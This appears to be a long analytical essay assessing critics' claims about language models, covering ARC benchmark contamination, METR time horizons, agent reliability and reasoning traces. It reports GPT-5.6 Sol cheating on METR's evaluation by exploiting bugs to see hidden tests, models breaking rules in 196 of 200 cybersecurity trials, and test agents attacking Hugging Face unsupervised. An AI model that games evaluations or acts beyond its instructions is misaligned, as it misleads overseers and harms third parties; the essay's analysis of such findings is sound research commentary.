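Chollet and colleagues found evidence that models now learn about ARC itself during training. The puzzles reach a model as grids of digits, and ARC Prize's prompt mentions neither ARC nor colors. Yet the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google system, included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6)". ARC's own displays use those colors for 3 and 6, so the model's training data almost certainly included a good deal of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether Google had included it on purpose, or how much it helped.

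Knowing hundreds of published puzzles might, to some extent, reveal the rule of a private one, though knowing the colors does not, because the same kind of author wrote the private puzzles using the same small set of concepts. Chollet and colleagues call this a new form of overfitting. A model can solve an unseen puzzle by reasoning and still benefit from having practiced on similar ones. The semi-private puzzles carry a further risk because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers to test their models.

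ARC-AGI-3 was a cleaner test at first because its format was new, but ARC Prize had previewed the games by August 2025 and has put 25 of them online. A company could build thousands of similar games from those to train on, and ARC Prize's account of Astra does not describe how OpenAI trained it. The efficiency measure does not solve this problem because it counts only the actions a solver takes within a game, not any practice beforehand. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, that practice would count against the system. People who play video games also have some practice, though ARC Prize did not select its testers for experience with puzzles.

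The rise from 0.43% to 100% between May and November 2026 has at least three possible causes: models that adapt better, harnesses that no longer discard the models' memory, and training on games of this type. Only the harness effect has been measured, at about 37 points between Astra's best scores, which leaves most of the rise to the other two.

Evidence from outside ARC avoids some of these doubts. OpenAI's July post cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. The model may still have read a great deal about the original game. The demonstration is also a single successful run, chosen for display, so we can't tell from it how often the model loses.

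Unsolved problems in mathematics are a stricter test, because a model cannot have memorized a proof that nobody has written. OpenAI says in the same post that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected whichever single link is removed, one can choose a set of closed loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. If the proof is right, the model cannot have obtained all of it by approximate retrieval in Kambhampati's sense. It may have combined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too, and most of their work is finding a combination that succeeds.

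OpenAI reports the result in half a sentence and does not say how many open problems the model tried and failed to solve. One success in ten attempts would be a very different achievement from one in ten thousand. A success of this kind is also weak evidence about tasks that are unfamiliar in Chollet's sense, because the problem, though unsolved, came from a familiar field. Mathematicians have written about networks for centuries, and a model can check each step of a proof as it goes.

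The same model that OpenAI credits with the conjecture scored 7.8% on simple grid games. Even with its memory intact, it scored 38.3% on the public ones, below OpenAI's own estimate for an average person. This fits the argument by Chollet and colleagues that reasoning models do reliably well where their training covers the field and something can verify an answer. The 2025 models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are new every year, were working in such a field. On this account, models can now produce new answers in kinds of task that many people have written about. Astra's games are the strongest evidence against this narrow reading, unless OpenAI had given it a lot of practice.

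### A fair test of novelty

Keeping puzzles secret is not enough for a fair test once models have trained on the puzzle format, because the format gives them information. The test also has to measure how much that information helps.

The most direct way to separate the benefit of practice from the ability to adapt is to control the training. Researchers would make two copies of an open model whose training data they know. They would train one on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and thousands of imitations, and the other on unrelated tasks with the same amount of computation. Both would then play the private games with their memory preserved. The difference between their scores would show how much practicing the format helps, and the second copy's score would be the better estimate of how well the model adapts. ARC Prize lacked this comparison for o3 in 2024, and the question remains open.

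Commercial models need another method, because outsiders cannot control their training. A tester could prepare a format in secret, announce it on the day of the test, and run only models whose weights were already fixed. ARC-AGI-3 came close to this in spring 2026, but the low scores then reflect both the models' unfamiliarity with the games and the forgetting caused by the harness. ARC Prize could now separate the two at little cost by rerunning an old model in a harness that preserves its memory. Ideally, the model's training would have ended before the summer 2025 preview. If it still scored near zero, the harness would account for little of the later gains.

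The test should also examine whether the solver has learned the rules or only a route to the goal. It could change a rule partway through a game, so that a control that lengthened an arm now shortens it. A solver with a correct model of the game should notice the first wrong prediction and adjust within a few moves, while one following a memorized routine would keep pressing the same control. People would play the altered games too, because a change that confuses everyone can't reveal a weakness specific to machines.

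The first score in each new format, compared with people's first-try scores, is the result to watch. If models fall to near zero whenever the format changes and recover after some months of training, then developers are training in skill one format at a time, as Chollet warned, even though the models adapt to new puzzles within each format. If the first scores rise from one format to the next until they match people's, his claim that the models' generalization is "intrinsically limited" will have lost its main support.

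## Can language models now work alone for hours?

Most of the critics only inferred that language models could not act alone for long, but LeCun said so directly at Davos on 23 January 2025. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said of agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act towards a goal, that "nobody knows how to do it". He had just listed persistent memory and complex planning among the things language models could not do. Earlier that month, according to ETCentric's *CES* (2025), he had predicted that AI agents would become ubiquitous, but not for 10 to 15 years.

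The Davos remark was about the systems of its time, so a later model cannot refute it. But his reason for it was that language models have no world model to plan with, and a language model that reliably worked alone for hours would count against that reason.

### What a time horizon measures

Most of the evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

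1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates.
2. METR puts a model in a harness that gives it tools, and runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on time and tokens.
3. A program scores every run. Software and staff then look for runs in which the model cheated.
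4. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the probability of success is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longer tasks. The model has to write software that matches payments from different time zones and currencies without processing any twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

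Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, admired the tasks but thought it a mistake to measure their difficulty by human time. Some tasks that take people seconds are hard for a model, and some that take people days are easy for it. METR agrees that horizons differ greatly between fields. A horizon is therefore a limited guide to work outside the test, but these differences do not account for the growth in horizons, because METR compares the models on the same tasks.

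A time horizon also differs from the time an agent spends working. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in two or three hours. Repetition doesn't make a task longer either, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

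### From four minutes to a working week

These are some of METR's figures, several of them as rounded by Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
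| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

When LeCun spoke at Davos, the best model on this list had a 50% chance of completing a 40-minute task. It was far from being able to work alone for a day, so his remark was a reasonable description of models at the time.

The individual figures are less reliable than the trend. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. METR (2026) then expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and GPT-5's figure rose to 3 hours and 34 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' figures by up to about a fifth. Opus 4.6's figure fell from 14 and a half hours to about 12.

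Opus 4.6's true horizon could be far from 12 hours, since METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The test depends on finding both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Claude Mythos Preview was even stronger, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

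In June 2026 METR got three very different figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated so often. Some of its runs exploited bugs to learn about the hidden tests, and one extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) worked out the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
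| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably gives too low a figure, since a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. But the usual rule is the relevant one for somebody who wants to leave an agent alone with a job, because a faked result is a failure even if the model could have done the task honestly. METR notes that OpenAI had to approve the text of this evaluation before publication.

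That September, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five long, difficult tasks to find out whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. A time horizon measured on software tasks is only indirect evidence of this. One of the five tasks was a version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, which Claude had to do on a limited budget. Another required it to judge conceptual arguments.

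On 20 November METR published new horizons using much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

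If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown nearly 700-fold in the three and a half years since GPT-4, doubling every four and a half months on average. A more recent doubling time of 3.6 months would mean that progress has sped up. However, the tasks have changed over that period, and the working-week figure is weak support for a precise rate because it is second-hand and has no uncertainty interval. The conclusion that horizons have grown from minutes to many hours does not depend on that figure, since even the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is about 85 times GPT-4's horizon.

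### Does success decay with length?

METR's data also make it possible to test something like LeCun's formula for accumulating errors on real work. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counting in human minutes. Then

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the simplest explanation of METR's results is a constant chance of failure in each minute of a task. This is LeCun's (1 − e)^n with minutes in place of tokens. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

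Once h is known, the formula predicts the success rate at every other length. An agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of length h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322h. METR publishes 80% horizons too, so the prediction is easy to check:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 h 49 min | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
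| Claude Opus 4.6, before the correction | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 63 minutes |

Ord had the first row and considered it close enough, given the noise. He found that his formula fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. He took this as a sign that a long task is a chain of smaller ones that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

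The formula fits the later rows much worse. Opus 4.5 reached 80% success only on tasks less than a third as long as the formula predicted. An agent whose success falls quickly on short tasks and slowly on long ones does not have a constant failure rate across the whole test.

Opus 4.5 could still have a constant failure rate within each task if that rate is higher for some tasks than for others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks, the hard ones, and 18 hours on the other 60%. On 28-minute tasks, it fails about half of the hard ones and almost none of the easy ones, so it succeeds about 80% of the time overall. On tasks of four and three quarter hours, it fails practically all of the hard ones but still completes most of the easy ones, so its overall success rate falls to 50%. These figures nearly match those for Opus 4.5, although the agent's failure rate never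 changes within a task. Ord had warned in a footnote that such a mixture could hide a constant rate.

METR has direct evidence that tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If only task length mattered, GPT-5 would succeed between 40% and 63% of the time on each of these tasks, and with six runs per task it would succeed every time on at most 7% of them. Whether GPT-5 finishes a two-hour job therefore depends mostly on the job, and much less on random variation between runs.

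Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula that allows the failure rate to change. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. If k is less than 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. For people, it was about 0.37. Bigger and newer models had lower failure rates throughout, but their k was no closer to the human value.

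In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord changed his mind and accepted in February 2026 that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate. Opus 4.5 puzzled him, because a k closer to the human value would have explained the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons, but Hamilton's estimate of its k was similar to other models'. A k of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, and the measured 27 minutes would need a k of about 0.48. With so few tasks, the difference could be noise.

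Hamilton concluded that agents "get better over time" within a task, but the data can't show this because they record how long a task takes people and whether the agent passed, not when a failed run went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same falling curve even if agents don't improve during a run.

The human comparison has the same problem. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord says that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives of an hour and a half, so the correct prediction is 0.4%, and people exceeded it by much more than he thought. They may be better than agents at repairing mistakes, or the figures may combine people of different abilities.

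This matters most for jobs that need high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Ord's original formula predicts a 99% success rate on tasks of about ten minutes. With k at 0.6, the figure is 37 seconds. METR's curve gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long as Hamilton's and fits the data equally well. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. A 50% horizon, however long, is therefore little help in deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised with something important.

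Agents do better on long tasks than LeCun's formula predicts from their 50% horizon, and worse on short ones. As the formula predicts, though, success falls with task length for every model METR has tested, even with tools and error messages to help.

### Outside the benchmark

METR chooses tasks that a program can score, which leaves out a lot of ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that few of the tasks involve scarce resources or serious consequences for a single mistake, and that none requires dealing with other agents. He also thinks the group of people who set the human times was too small and unrepresentative. METR acknowledges most of the differences from real work. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result rather than relying on automatic tests.

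AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave the share of its research tasks that agents complete on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Over half of the two-to-four-hour tasks and almost two thirds of the longer ones still needed a person. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

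These results imply a 50% horizon below three hours on OpenAI's own research tasks, compared with about a working week for Astra on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's benchmark is badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it will improve. He calculates that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

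Naam is right about the gap. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of a professional's usual work, because its tasks are for someone new to the project. But the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI estimates the length and success of its tasks from everyday use, and its researchers may give agents different work as the agents improve. The success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so the weaker performance on real work doesn't mean progress has stalled.

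In OpenAI's figures, as in METR's data, success falls more slowly with task length than LeCun's formula implies. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so a 46% success rate on tasks of around three hours would fall to 21% at around six hours, but OpenAI measured 35%.

GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggests that models are much less able to work alone for hours. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and software engineering, and Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on a Turkish technology site, each task had an eight-hour limit. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, at about $51 a task, and GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%. The article also reports that only one model scored above zero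 in finance, where an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files, and that no model did in law.

A low score on GDPx is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do in the same eight hours. Safety filters also lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, according to SemiAnalysis, and Astra would come first without the three fields the filters affected. Fourteen startups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks, and they benefit if the models appear to have gaps. However, the models also broke at least one of their rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, a result that does not depend on how hard the tasks were. A manager would not say that an agent can work alone if it finishes a long job by breaking its instructions.

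Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours, building an entire app similar to the messaging service Slack. At about the same time, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of under five hours. These figures are compatible because the first is how long Claude ran in a successful case that the company chose to publicize, while the second is how hard a task the model finishes half the time. The run shows that a model can keep going for 30 hours, but not how often it would succeed if asked again.

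METR spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, and published the results on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Human researchers remained in control, and much of the gain came from using models as assistants. METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". The evidence for large benefits from AI is therefore stronger than the evidence for AI working alone. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that persuaded METR.

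In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face over about three days without anyone directing them. This is evidence that language-model agents can act without supervision for long periods.

### Finishing a job and choosing one

The agents described above were all given a task. Autonomy in Chollet's sense also includes setting one's own goals, and a week of programming to a specification doesn't show that a system can do that.

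METR's November tests came closer to this by asking for judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning probably explains the difference from coding, since it is easy to reward a program that passes its tests but hard to reward a good choice of research question. Designing an evaluation is still an assigned task, but much of the work is deciding what is worth measuring. The result is some evidence that models are weak at this, though the judges all worked for METR, and the summary doesn't give the number of designs or compare them with designs by people.

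To find out whether agents can do long assigned tasks, researchers could take jobs from companies' backlogs that nobody has yet tried with an agent. Half would go to agents, with nobody answering their questions, and half to contractors. The people who requested the work would decide whether to accept it without repairs, and wouldn't know who had done it. Some jobs should include irreversible steps, carried out on a copy of a live system, since mistakes rarely carry a penalty in METR's tasks. If agents matched the contractors on jobs lasting several days, LeCun's reason for doubting them would be very hard to defend, at least for work done on a computer.

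The same test could settle the argument about decay if researchers ran each job many times and recorded when each failed run first went wrong. If the failure rate is constant, the same share of the remaining runs would go wrong in each hour. If agents become more reliable as they go, that share would fall. If a few obstacles cause most failures, most of the failed runs would go wrong at the same few places.

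Testing how well agents choose goals needs a different experiment. Researchers could give agents and people the same budget and the same broad purpose for a month, such as making a piece of public software more useful, and let them choose their own projects. Experts who didn't know who had chosen each project would rank the choices and, separately, how well each project was carried out. An agent that executed well but chose badly would fit Chollet's description of automation, while one that chose as well as the people did would have the practical part of what he called autonomy.

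Chollet's stronger idea, a system with goals that are its own, is harder to test. A useful first test would be to give an agent no assignment, then vary the wording of the prompt, restart the agent and change the harness. If its aims changed every time, they probably came from the prompt. If it kept returning to the same aim, even to its own disadvantage, the aim would have to come from training. People also get many of their goals from upbringing, so whether to call such an aim the agent's own depends partly on a definition that Chollet did not provide.

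## What the critics say now, and whether reasoning models are still language models

Most of the results that count against the critics come from reasoning models, so a critic can reply that he was writing about different systems. Chollet more or less said so in December 2024. Kambhampati's group argued a few months later that a reasoning model is an ordinary language model with extra training. That position is harder for a critic to defend, because it means the old claims still apply to reasoning models. LeCun has paid little attention to the distinction and now argues mostly about the physical world.

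### Chollet's case that o3 was something new

When OpenAI's o3 passed 75% on the original ARC puzzles, Chollet wrote in the analysis published by ARC Prize that it "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm". He meant that earlier models could only fetch and apply stored programs, and could not recombine their knowledge when a problem needed a new one. He thought that o3 assembled new programs out of old pieces, and that each program was a chain of thought in English that the model both wrote and carried out.

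Chollet suggested, labeling it speculation, that o3 might be searching among many possible chains of thought while a second model judged which were promising, much as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero examines possible moves. The system had used tens of millions of tokens on a single puzzle, which Chollet attributed to exploring an enormous number of paths and backing out of the bad ones.

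If François Chollet was right about how o3 worked, it largely confirmed the approach he had been recommending, a program search guided by deep learning. He noted two differences from that approach. o3's programs were written in English, so they couldn't be run and checked against the examples. Another model had to judge them instead, and it might judge badly on unfamiliar tasks. The system also depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labeled, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

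That day Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was also no longer sure that o3 counted as a language model, because "a whole lot more" than next-token prediction seemed to be going on.

### Did o3 run a guided search?

ARC Prize's own figures for the semi-private puzzles allow a rough check. Dividing the total number of tokens by the number of attempts gives the length of each attempt:

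| Setting | Puzzles | Attempts per puzzle | Total tokens | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 100 | 6 | 33.5 million | About 55,800 |
| Larger | 100 | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | About 55,700 |

With about 170 times as much computation, the system made about 170 times as many attempts, each as long as before, though on the public puzzles the attempts were shorter, at about 23,000 tokens compared with 46,000. A guided search with a bigger budget would normally explore promising paths further. The figures fit a simpler procedure: OpenAI ran the same model 1,024 times and chose among the answers, perhaps by taking the most common one.

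This does not rule out a search inside each attempt, or a second model that chose among the attempts. OpenAI treats the workings of its models as trade secrets. But the token count, Chollet's main evidence for a guided search, can be explained without one. Judging by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's results on ARC-AGI-2, high scores probably don't require hidden search software either.

### The case that only the training changed

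DeepSeek's training method for R1 is the best public evidence of what a reasoning model is. DeepSeek took an ordinary pretrained model and rewarded it for answers that a checking program accepted. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, point out that the model wrote several completions for each question and the program scored only the final answer in each, not the intermediate text.

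This recipe adds no new component to the model. R1 has the same architecture as any other language model and differs only in which texts it makes probable. It generates its intermediate text and its answer in the same way, although the marker between them looks like a switch from thinking to speaking. The group also points out that developers can train a second language model on R1's verified outputs and get most of the improvement without reinforcement learning. "There is no extra magic," Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine in 2026.

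With this way of scoring, the model learns nothing from a question unless at least one of its completions is right. If the developers take 16 completions per question, a starting model that is right one time in ten will get at least one right on 81% of the questions, and a model that is right one time in a thousand will do so on 1.6%. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, and can then move on to slightly harder questions. For this reason, the group expects progress in steps rather than a sudden general ability to reason.

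They make an exception for systems that run a model many times and choose among the results. An ordinary language model starts printing its answer immediately, but such a system may not choose the first word until the end of its work. By this standard, R1 is a language model, and the o3 that ARC Prize tested was a language model inside a larger system.

Chollet wrote that o3's improvement over the GPT series "proves that architecture is everything". R1 is a counterexample to that as a general statement, because it improved enormously without a change in architecture. His claim that nobody could have got o3's results by giving GPT-4 more data and computation is more defensible, and it is about scaling up the old kind of training.

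Arguing about the name "language model" is less useful than asking what each of the original arguments depends on:

| Argument | What it depends on | Does this describe R1? |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: errors accumulate | The model writes one token at a time and cannot delete any | Yes |
| LeCun and Kambhampati: too little computation | The computation for each answer is fixed | Only if R1 has to answer at once |
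| Kambhampati: approximate retrieval | The model learned its skills by predicting what people wrote | Partly, since later training rewarded correct answers |
| Chollet: no adaptation to new tasks | The model only fetches and applies stored programs | Disputed |

R1 is the kind of autoregressive language model to which LeCun's formula and Kambhampati's 2024 paper apply. That paper claimed that such models cannot plan "by themselves". In tests by Kambhampati's group in 2025, R1 solved 582 of 600 plain Blocksworld problems and 256 of the 600 disguised with misleading words, at about a twentieth of the price of o1-preview. If the group treats R1 as an ordinary language model, the 2024 claim must apply to it too.

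The critics also point out, correctly, that variable-length answers are not new, since even the first ChatGPT could write scratch work before answering. But this weakens their older argument, which relied on the constant time a model spends on each token.

### Chollet: more than zero

In February 2024, in a post that Willison reproduces, Chollet described language models as "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" that works by memorization and interpolation. In January 2025, after the o3 result, he wrote that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 "exhibits non-zero fluid intelligence". He added that ARC-AGI-1 was about the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, and that passing it reveals little about how intelligent a system is or how close it is to human intelligence.

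This was a real change of position, since he had thought earlier models had no fluid intelligence. But he also gave the result less weight than he had said he would. In June 2024 he told Patel that a score of 80% would "quite possibly" mean language models were on track to AGI. The model's training on public ARC puzzles and its cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle are fair reasons for caution. The simplicity of the test is a weaker reason, because he already knew about it when he answered Patel.

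Models may also reach correct answers without fluid intelligence. According to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, found that reasoning models could do very well on analogy-like visual puzzles by using what her group called "surface-level shortcuts". A model that relies on a shortcut should fail when the puzzle is changed so that the shortcut no longer works, which is a reason to test models on altered versions of puzzles they have solved.

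In his analysis of o3, Chollet expected the model to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The released o3 scored well below 30%, though it was a different model from the one he had seen. He also wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI.

By that test, AGI had not arrived in March 2026, when models still failed at the ARC-AGI-3 games. The best models have since mastered them. Another ARC-AGI-3 score will be weaker evidence about Chollet's position than whether his organization can still design a fourth set of tasks that people find easy and models cannot do, and how long models take to master it.

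### Kambhampati: why do reasoning models work?

Kambhampati no longer disputes that reasoning models solve problems that defeated GPT-4. When a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in May 2026, he told Quanta Magazine, "We are in wondrous times." The problem is to find how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He now disputes the usual explanation, that the models work because they think through problems in their chains of thought.

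His group calls the intermediate text "derivational traces" and has tested whether its content matters. In 2025, according to Quanta Magazine, the lab replaced all of a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. In another experiment, a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones, even when its final answer was right.

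Checking a trace is difficult with R1, which can write more than 30 pages about a small problem. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore examined models that imitate a known algorithm. SearchFormer, one of these, was trained on records of A*, a standard route-finding method that keeps a list of points still to explore, so a program can check whether its traces follow the rules of A*. The traces looked right, but a significant fraction broke the rules. The model removed points that were not on the list, or worked out one route and gave an unrelated one as its answer. The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the errors.

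Researchers at New York University also showed in 2024 that rows of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Wei and colleagues had found no such benefit in 2022, probably because a model has to learn to use the dots in training, and they only prompted theirs. A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that 30% to 60% of the thinking steps in leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to math questions. Removing half the steps reduced accuracy only slightly.

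Kambhampati concludes that the traces are "mumblings". He hypothesizes that a reasoning model still does approximate retrieval, and that the intermediate tokens make it more likely to retrieve something useful, as muttering related words can jog a person's memory. A model that shows its work may only be copying the style of people who learned to do so in school math. His group presented the position paper "Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!" at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. He gave an invited talk, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models* (2026), in the same month.

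The evidence is strong that a trace is an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer, but weaker on whether the trace's content matters. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, inserting a single error ruined most of Command R7B's solutions, which should not happen if traces are mumblings. This result and that of the replacement experiment could both be true if a model can learn to answer after useless text but relies on the text when training has made it useful. The replacement experiment used one formal task, while R1 was trained on a huge variety of questions, so the findings from one may not apply to the other.

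Kambhampati has also softened the retrieval hypothesis. In 2023 he attributed the models' successes to recall. He now places reasoning models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. His group wrote in 2025 that "the jury is still out" on whether the models had moved beyond approximate retrieval.

They describe the training of R1 as compiling reasoning into retrieval. The checking program's verdicts gradually shape the model until it guesses right without the program. LeCun's own design includes a similar step, in which a fast module learns to copy a slow planner's results. But if compiled retrieval can produce valid plans for new problems with hundreds of objects, calling it retrieval no longer implies that the model cannot plan. The hypothesis then has to predict something else. Kambhampati predicts that a model will do well up to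 about the length and difficulty of the problems in its training and collapse beyond that limit, which he calls the inference horizon.

He cites the Apple puzzles as an example of such a collapse. Sébastien Bubeck, first author of the 2023 paper on GPT-4's "sparks" of general intelligence and now at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that those results were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 on do not have the problem. The 2026 study that reported a similar collapse in GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview doesn't test his claim about newer models, because both predate GPT-5.5. Anyone with access to a newer model could check it by repeating the Tower of Hanoi test.

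### Do test suites and proof checkers vindicate LLM-Modulo?

Today's most useful agents closely resemble LLM-Modulo, the loop Kambhampati recommended in 2024, in which a language model proposes solutions and a program checks them. Coding agents run test suites, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that such software is one reason the models work so well, and Mitchell has made the same point. As engineering advice, LLM-Modulo has held up better than almost anything else the critics wrote.

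The resemblance is only partial, though. In LLM-Modulo, the loop ends when the checking programs accept the plan, so every plan that comes out is correct. A typical coding agent stops when the model's output marks the job as finished, and the model may have skipped the tests or written them itself. A test suite also covers only the cases somebody thought of, whereas VAL checks every step of a plan. Passing tests is therefore a much weaker guarantee, especially since METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs to learn about hidden tests. Lean comes closer to VAL, but it confirms only that a proof establishes a given formal statement, and a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one.

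Kambhampati's group extends its LLM-Modulo idea to reasoning models by calling their training "train time LLM-Modulo", since a checking program selects the outputs that the model learns from. This describes the training well, but it does not support the claim that language models cannot plan by themselves, because R1 had no checker when it solved planning problems.

Models also succeed without a checker on problems where one would help. Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether OpenAI had used Lean to verify the unit distance proof. He replied that the model reasons as a person would, and "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". If that is accurate, the model didn't need an external verifier to find the proof, although mathematicians still had to check it before anyone could rely on it.

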